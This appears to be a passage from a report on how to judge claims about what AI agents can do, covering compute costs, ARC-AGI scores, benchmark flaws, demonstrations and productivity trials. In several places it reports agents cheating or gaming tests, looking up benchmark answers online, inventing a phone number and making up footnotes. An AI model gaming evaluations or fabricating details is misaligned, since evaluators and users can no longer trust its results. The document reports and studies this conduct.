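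Lean and Mathlib deserve little credit for the breakthrough under the rule about what was new, since both had been available for years. Most of the credit belongs jointly to Claude and Alpöge, and some belongs to the October results they built on, though any percentages would be guesses.

| Claim | After the proof |
|---|---|
| An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is decades away | Refuted |
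| AI can't contribute important ideas to a major proof | Refuted, on Alpöge's account |
| Current AI can't prove the hypothesis from the problem alone | Still standing |
| AI can't find such a proof without a proof checker | Untested |
| AI agents can't organize a wedding | Unaffected |

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Tao was talking about AI-assisted work, so the proof counts against his guess despite Alpöge's guidance. That guidance does matter for claims about AI working alone, but it doesn't show that AI needs guidance throughout mathematics. OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and Torres notes that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

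Marcus also wrote that he hadn't heard of any new techniques in the proof, which would make it weaker evidence that AI can have original ideas. But Alpöge describes several ideas in it as new. Rubinstein's guide for human readers runs to 265 pages and leaves 13 steps unproved, so other mathematicians may need a long time to judge how original the argument is.

Scorers should treat Marcus's statement that current AI could not have done it alone like any other claim that AI cannot do a task. It would be refuted if a model from November 2026 or earlier found a proof given only the problem, general tools and a script that types "keep going".

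## Counting success that costs a great deal of compute

An agent may do a task without human help but use an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Suppose an agent plans a family holiday perfectly but uses $5,000 of compute, when a travel agent would have charged $100. An optimist will count this as a success. A skeptic who said "agents can't plan a holiday" may reply that nobody would use such an agent. The claim didn't mention price, so the scorer has to decide whether it implied a price limit.

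### The cost of one success

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once, so a success costs *c*/*p*. Someone also has to find out which attempts worked. If it costs *v* to check each one:

cost per success = (*c* + *v*) / *p*

Suppose two agents prepare holiday bookings. An employee who earns $30 an hour spends six minutes checking each booking before paying, so each check costs $3. A person would take an hour to prepare the same booking and would get it right 85% of the time.

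| Who prepares the booking | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success, without checking | Cost per success, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | $2 | 25% | $8 | $20 |
| Weak agent | $0.10 | 2% | $5 | $155 |
| Person | $30 | 85% | $35 | $39 |

The weak agent looks cheapest only if we leave out the cost of having a person check about 50 bookings to find a good one. If a program could do each check for one cent, the weak agent would cost only $5.50 per success.

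As with pass@k, many low-compute attempts help only when a person or program can recognize a correct answer, and a checker's mistakes can make the results unreliable. Suppose the employee approves every correct booking but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 bookings by the weak agent, the employee approves 20 correct ones and 49 wrong ones, so 71% of the approved bookings are wrong. For the strong agent, the figure is only 13%. Without a checker, the agent could submit its most common answer, but that works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

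ARC Prize (2025), a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests, made a similar point about automation in general. It judged that AI could reliably take over tasks where the model knows the subject and gets verifiable feedback, but warned that building the checkers "is not free".

### ARC-AGI and o3

The best-documented case of a success that took a great deal of compute comes from ARC Prize's first test, ARC-AGI-1. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in 2019 to measure how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule connects single blue squares with lines, and every rectangle that a line crosses turns blue. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* calls the puzzles trivial for humans,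 but no AI system solved the test until late 2024.

Chollet thought of language models as stores of millions of small programs learned from human writing. In his view, a model responds to a prompt by fetching the program that fits and running it. He called this "memorize, fetch, apply" and argued that a system that works this way can't adapt to anything really new. The scores supported him. GPT-3 got 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o got 5% in 2024, although simple programs that tried one combination of rules after another had reached up to 50% years earlier.

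On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced results for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI hadn't yet released. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its scores on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps unpublished:

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle, at the prices now listed | $26 | $4,560 |
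| Cost per success | $34 | About $5,200 |

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. On low compute, o3 therefore cost about seven times as much per success as a person, and on high compute about a thousand times as much. Switching from low to high compute raised the score by 12 percentage points and cost about $38,000 for each extra puzzle solved.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 had fixed the limitation he had described. He credited a new design, since giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced these scores. His claim about the older models therefore still holds. A claim that *no* language model could adapt to new puzzles is false if o3 counts as a language model, but Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, wasn't sure that it did. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't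 tested a version without that training.

### From $3,400 a puzzle to two cents

The estimated cost of the same o3 run has changed twice since then. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize at first published a cost only for low compute. Willison noted that 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677 at low compute, or about $17 each. The high-compute setting used 172 times as much compute, which put the cost of those puzzles at over $1.1 million.

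In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, a very expensive OpenAI model. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that the high-compute estimate, previously about $3,400 per puzzle, could now be as much as $30,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the $4,560 in the table. The number of tokens the model had used, 5.7 billion, did not change. A scorer should therefore record the number of tokens and the date of the price list as well as the cost in dollars.

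Customers couldn't buy the December result at any of these prices. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less compute available, and it scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

The same score now costs far less. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a Chinese model, dated 31 July 2026, that scores 89.0% at two cents per puzzle. That is less than 1/200,000 of the listed price for o3 on high compute about 19 months earlier. Cheaper reasoning may not explain all of the drop, because newer models have probably been trained on more puzzles of this kind. In 2025, ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's colour codes correctly, although the instructions hadn't mentioned them.

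### The later versions of the test

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. The released o3 scored under 3% on it. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq had reached 54% at about $30 per puzzle, using Gemini 3 Pro with a scaffold that repeatedly improved the model's answers. DeepSeek's model then scored 61.4% for four cents.

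Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% target in the contest whose results were released on 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the contest's compute budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, so entrants can't reach a high score by spending heavily on compute.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts agents into simple games without telling them the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's September scores as 62.7% for about $26,000 with a standard scaffold, and 99.9% for about $19,000 with one that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. With the standard scaffold, reducing the model's reasoning effort to medium lowered the score to 38.6% and raised the cost to $48,000, because the model needed more moves to finish the games.

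By December, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% with the scaffold that preserves reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard scaffold, 81.2%. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

### Ten thousand agents and a $20,000 compiler

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions can break down is a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solutions can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

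That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of one agent working without a break. If an agent cost $1 an hour, the run cost $880,000, and at $10 an hour it cost $8.8 million. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, even an accurate figure for the run leaves out the cost of finding the method.

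The second case is much cheaper. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues report that the compiler could compile Linux, a large and widely used operating system, and passed most of the standard tests, though the agents struggled with speeding up the compiled code and with subtle violations of the language's rules. At $100 an hour, $20,000 pays for 200 hours of a programmer's time, or five weeks. Few programmers could write such a compiler in five weeks, so Claude was probably cheaper than a person, even counting some of Carlini's time.

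Both tasks can be checked automatically with little compute. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof, and a compiler either passes a test or fails it, so thousands of agents could try different approaches without anyone reading most of the results. The same compute would help much less with planning a wedding, because a person has to judge each plan.

### Did the agents only search?

Skeptics can argue that a success that uses a lot of compute shows only that the search was long. With enough attempts, even a very poor method will find some right answers. Toby Ord pointed out that o3 needed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle for its best score, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Chollet suspected that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judged which were promising, and Willison compared this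 to a brute-force chess computer. On this view, the extra compute produced the score, and the model understood the puzzles no better than before.

The argument is right that search can achieve a lot, since simple programs had solved up to half of the ARC puzzles by searching. But o3 had already scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, so the other 1,018 attempts added only 12 percentage points. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens and may itself have included some search.

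Even so, something must have directed the search towards promising answers. A five-by-five grid with ten colours has 10²⁵ possible answers, and 1,024 random guesses would almost never include the right one. Directing the search well is a large part of what people mean by ability. A scorer can test for this by giving an older model, or a program that tries combinations at random, the same budget. If they fail where the new model succeeds, the money alone doesn't explain the success.

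Optimists also argue that "cannot" never meant "cannot cheaply". The first Moon landing was very expensive, but it still refuted the claim that people couldn't get there. This argument is convincing when a skeptic said that a task was impossible or that a whole method would never work, but weaker when the claim was about jobs or products. "Agents can't replace travel agents" is partly about price, so an agent that costs $5,000 per holiday plan doesn't refute it. Speakers who care about price can set a cost limit, as Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did in their bet.

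Expensive successes also matter because prices can fall quickly. Kapoor and colleagues treat them as early warnings of abilities that may soon be widespread. Their App Store experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking the app's status, so a better-organized second attempt could be far cheaper.

### Two dates for each task

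The scorer can avoid much of this argument by recording two dates for each task, when an agent first succeeds at any price and when one first succeeds for less than the cost of paying a human. Both dates should use the same success threshold. The agent's cost should include failed attempts, checking and any human help, and the human price should be for work of the same quality.

| Task | First known success at any price | First success below human cost |
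|---|---|---|
| Score 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | 20 December 2024, at about $4,560 per puzzle | By 31 July 2026, at $0.02 against about $5 |
| Write a C compiler that can compile Linux | February 2026, at about $20,000 | Probably the same month |
| Prove that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up under a smooth force | 8 September 2026, cost unknown | No human price to compare |

A claim that AI can't do a task at all is wrong once an AI system does it, however much the compute costs. A claim that AI can't do it as cheaply as a person, or isn't worth paying for, stays open until the cost falls far enough. A skeptic who said in mid-2024 that AI couldn't solve ARC puzzles was wrong within months, but one who said that people would still be cheaper at the end of that year may well have been right.

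The second date is often harder to find, because a famous first success gets more attention than a later drop in price. DeepSeek's result shows that AI had become cheaper than people at ARC-AGI-1 by July 2026, but another model may have got there earlier. Scoring an optimist who predicted in December 2024 that this would happen within a year would require searching ARC Prize's records for the first system to reach 85% for less than $5 per puzzle.

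## What benchmarks and demonstrations can prove

ARC Prize's scores come from a benchmark, while the evidence about the C compiler comes from a demonstration, a single project that someone carries out and describes in public. The two kinds of evidence bear on different claims that agents can't do a task:

| Evidence | A claim it can refute | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| An agent books 140 of the 200 holidays in a benchmark | "Agents fail at most bookings like these" | "This agent gets fewer than 90% of such bookings right" |
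| A video of one success | "No agent can book a holiday" | None |
| A video of one failure | None | "This agent doesn't succeed every time" |
| A fully documented attempt at one real holiday | "No agent can book a real holiday" | "This agent failed because it lost track of the budget", if the log shows it |

### Why benchmark scores can be too high

An agent with web access can sometimes find a benchmark's answers online. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on tasks from nine benchmarks. They caught some agents searching for the answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of doing the task. They also discarded all the results from one customer-service scaffold because benchmark data had leaked into it.

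Agents can cheat in other ways too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. A scorer should count cheated attempts as failures, since the agent didn't do the task, and publish the number of them.

Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's. In their essay on real-world tests, Kapoor and colleagues point out that a benchmark needs precise tasks that a computer can grade, and that these are also the easiest tasks to train on. Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also a training platform. A high score still refutes a claim that agents cannot do the benchmark's tasks, but it is weaker evidence that they can do work that looks different.

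Automatic grading is another problem, and METR has measured its effect on SWE-bench Verified. A fix passes the benchmark if it passes a set of tests, but in the open-source projects behind the benchmark, maintainers decide whether to accept a change. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which.

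The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with automatic grading, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

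This is strong evidence against the claim that an agent with a score of 60% can resolve 60% of real software faults. It is much weaker evidence for the skeptical claim that agents can't write acceptable code, because the maintainers accepted many of the fixes. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

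### Why they can be too low

METR also checked how often the tests rejected valid work. The maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 software faults, and found wrongful rejections on only one of the 27 (3.7%). With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

Other benchmarks may be worse, because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real projects can be too strict, since developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every correct solution. Faulty benchmarks seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research organization Epoch AI reviewed several benchmarks, approved one, called three flawed and lacked the information to judge four others.

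A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards blocked some prompts that testers sent to Claude Fable 5. Depending on the set-up, the tester got either a refusal or an answer from a different model, Opus 4.8. A refusal should count as a failure if the claim is about the product on sale, but not if the claim is about what the model could do. An answer from Opus 4.8 isn't evidence about Fable 5's ability.

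A benchmark's instructions can also hide what an agent is able to do. The instructions for AssistantBench, which tests agents on web tasks, say not to guess. In the tests for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.1 find correct answers and then withhold them because it wasn't sure.

Another reason for low scores is low budgets. A benchmark can have hundreds of tasks, so testers can't spend on each one the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on its compiler. A weak scaffold can also hide a lot of ability, as Naptime showed with GPT-4 Turbo.

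### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses people instead of software to grade AI agents' work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including 3D models, advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

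When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The latest top score is 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5. Early reports put Fable 5's score at 16.1%, but US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Testers should always publish this worst-case score when they leave tasks out.

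Better models probably explain only part of the increase since 2025. Agents originally had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had $150 and up to 24 hours. Fable 5 also worked with a second agent that checked each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on older models matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. An evaluator could discover this only by opening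 the 3D file.

Even the first score, 2.5%, refuted the claim that no agent could do a freelance project to a professional standard. The latest scores support the claim that the agents tested can't do most of these projects. They don't show whether agents could replace freelancers, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the projects are so self-contained that even a high score wouldn't show that AI could automate whole professions.

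Benchmarks of paid work can give very different impressions of the same model. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 matched human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic job tasks. The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. METR's time horizons are based on agents doing worse at tasks that take people longer, but agents did no worse on the index's longer projects, so a time horizon measured on programming tasks is a poor guide to which freelance projects an agent can do.

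### Demonstrations of success and failure

If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and its makers record 20 attempts, they have an 88% chance of at least one success to show. If another agent succeeds 80% of the time and a critic tries it five times, the critic has a 67% chance of at least one failure to post. Viewers who see only that success and that failure could easily conclude that the first agent is better.

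Selective reporting can also make AI-written research look better than it is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many papers to conferences and announce only the accepted ones. The test of the AI Scientist-v2 system is easier to interpret because readers know that three papers went to reviewers and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

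Hidden human help can mislead viewers just as much. Kapoor and colleagues describe a test in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and tried to game the test when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. The researchers reported both results. If they had published only the second, the agent would have appeared to succeed without help.

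Demonstrations of failure often use one prompt, a free or outdated model and no second attempt. Epoch AI's February 2026 test was more careful. Researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from Ho's own job: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. Ho named the models, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and described the retries. Claude also got about 40 comments on its article over two rounds of feedback. None of the results was good enough for Ho to use.

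The copying task shows why it helps to try more than one system. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled to copy the text at all. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. A video of Claude's attempt would have been accurate, but poor evidence for the claim that "agents can't copy an article into a website".

Evidence of failure also goes out of date. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had scored 65% on average on a new set of tasks from Epoch AI's work. Agents could earn partial credit, so they didn't necessarily complete 65% of the tasks, and Epoch AI concluded that AI couldn't yet do its staff's jobs. But anyone using the February failures as evidence about today's agents should first repeat Ho's tasks with a current model.

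Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers state how much human help they allow, release the agent's logs and report what the agent actually did. The same standard can apply to successes and failures:

| What to publish | For a success | For a failure |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model, date, settings and scaffold | The same, and why the tester chose it over stronger systems |
| Instructions | The full prompt and any examples | The full prompt and at least one reworded version |
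| Attempts | The total, including practice runs | The total, including any successes |
| Human help | Every intervention, and the work of setting up | The same, and any obstacle a person could have removed |
| Budget | Time and money spent | Time and money allowed, and whether the agent ran out |
| Result | The finished product, so that others can test it | The failed product and the point where it went wrong |
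| Log | The complete record | The complete record |

Publishing the product matters because a demonstration can succeed at one thing and fail at another. In January 2026, hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor spent a week writing a web browser with over a million lines of code. It displayed simple websites, but users reported that the welcome page could freeze. The project refuted the claim that agents can't keep working on one program for a week, but not the claim that they can't make a browser people would want to use.

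### CRUX and the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues define an open-world evaluation as a test in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks in a realistic setting. People may help the agent past obstacles, and the researchers study the log as well as the result. The group's CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) aims to run such tests regularly.

The first was the App Store experiment, in which the agent used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers were more interested in whether the agent could deal with Apple's forms and reviewers than in the programming. After two practice runs that didn't involve Apple, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

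The agent made two errors. It couldn't find the login details the researchers had given it for the Apple developer account, so a person had to help, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. The run cost roughly $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking for Apple's decision every five minutes. Setting up the agent had taken eight hours of human work and about $50 more.

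People also created the developer account and approved the final release, as Apple's rules require. Anyone who claims that an agent can't publish an app "alone" should say whether those steps count as help.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. One run can't show which of two agents is better, because the same agent might do better or worse next time. Other researchers can't repeat the test exactly, since websites change and later agents may find hints online. Judging the result may require an expert. When people intervene, it is hard to separate their contribution from the agent's. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so researchers may miss mistakes.

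Most of these limits matter more when the agent fails. Even if the run was unusual, the app did reach the App Store, but if Apple had rejected it, the cause might have been bad luck or a fault in the scaffold.

### Shadow evaluations of AI research

In the summer of 2026, CRUX researchers tested whether agents could do original AI research. In their method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the main question from a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade what it produces. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

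The two papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for the model and extra computing power for experiments. The questions contained no hints about promising approaches.

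The agents did all the research engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors, but the only error that needed human help was a fault in the scaffold. The researchers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers.

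The authors still rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewer available to the agents never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

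Two failures in two attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of 78%, by the arithmetic used earlier for runs of failures. A rate that high is hard to believe given the very low grades and the detailed logs. The researchers also gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, and it too failed to make an original contribution. It had the opposite budget problem, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

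The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so they weren't neutral. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A related study, *Into the Unknown* (2026), gives scientists three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without saying which model wrote which. This prevents favouritism between models, but the scientists could still be prejudiced against AI.

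The results refute the claim that agents can't do the engineering for research projects like these. They are also fairly good evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't produce a top conference paper on its own. They are weak evidence about stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. They are even weaker evidence for the claim that "AI can't do original research", because they cover only two questions in one field. OpenAI's agents published their Navier–Stokes proof within weeks, on a problem where a computer could check the answer.

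## What field trials and adoption data can prove

Suppose an agent books holidays correctly nine times in ten, and a travel agency gives it to its staff. Selling a holiday used to take an employee an hour, with 40 minutes spent talking to the customer and 20 making the bookings. Now the agent makes the bookings and the employee checks them in five minutes. Each sale takes 45 minutes, so an employee has time to sell a third more holidays. But if no more customers come in, the agency sells only as many as before, and other agencies may decide the agent isn't worth buying.

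This agent can do the task and saves time, although sales are flat and few agencies use it. A skeptic could have made a claim about any of those four things:

| | The skeptic's claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Agents can't book holidays" | A test in which an agent books them at the chosen success rate |
| Time | "Agents don't save travel agents any time" | A trial that compares hours worked with and without the agent |
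| Output | "Agents won't help agencies sell more" | Sales that grow faster at agencies with the agent than at similar ones without it |
| Use | "Travel agencies won't use agents" | A count of the agencies that use them regularly |

A skeptic's wording usually shows whether the claim is about ability, output or use. "Can't" followed by a task is about ability, while remarks about profits, jobs or hype are mostly about output or use. Optimists' claims need to be sorted the same way. Sam Altman's forecast that agents would make a real difference to what companies produce in 2025 was about output, so no benchmark score could confirm it.

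A failure at a later step doesn't refute a success at an earlier one, so flat sales don't show that the agent can't book holidays. Success at a later step is evidence of success at an earlier one, but the evidence is weaker when the steps are further apart. If a careful trial finds that the agent saves 15 minutes per holiday, the agent must be getting many of the bookings right. Rising sales are weaker evidence of that, because they can have other causes, and an agency can buy software that doesn't work.

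### METR's trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that tested whether AI saves programmers time. The trial followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

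The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

Random assignment makes the trial good evidence that the tools of early 2025 slowed these developers down. It isn't good evidence that AI couldn't program, since a tool can write correct code and still take more time to instruct and check than it saves. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, so they needed less help than most programmers. The trial is now out of date, and a skeptic of today's agents needs newer data.

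METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). The intervals therefore don't rule out a slowdown for either group.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules.

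Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, saving 25% overall. If the developer holds back the five tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will show no saving.

An outside reanalysis supports this explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. If developers can partly predict which tasks AI will speed up, the tasks they held back would probably have shown larger gains. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

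Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to record how long each task took. Others finished fewer of the tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none.

Optimists soon overstated the new results. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts announcing that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That number came from ten people, and METR had warned against relying on it.

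Surveys can measure how much AI helps people without making them work without it, but the first trial showed how wrong people's answers can be. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew that participants in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect.

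Another solution is to give everyone AI and compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, and everyone did the same task, so developers couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI best. But the design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, so it can't test the claim that AI doesn't save time.

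### Twice as many code changes at one company

Even when AI saves programmers time, they may not produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it adds the change to the program.

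The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

When managers reward a number, people can raise it without doing more work, and developers could do so by splitting each change into several smaller ones. Here, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output changed little right after the announcement. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months of use. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. This is fairly convincing evidence that the developers wrote more code, but it doesn't measure how useful that code was.

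It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that point, and adjusted for company-wide trends using other developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that those methods underestimate a benefit that grows with practice.

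The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which counts against the claim that AI filled the company's software with obvious faults. But people only reverse changes whose faults they notice, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews largely replaced human ones, and there is reason to worry about that because software maintainers in METR's study rejected many AI fixes that had passed automatic tests.

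He and colleagues call their results an upper bound for the industry, because the company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856. The gains were much larger in newer projects (44%) than in those started before 2022 (12%, which could be due to chance). A skeptic about AI's value for old software and an optimist about its value for new software could therefore both be right at the same company.

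### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI when the adopters started may have been using it privately.

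The study covers tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on their own. The combined effect of all three shrinks at each stage between writing code and releasing software:

| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
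| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

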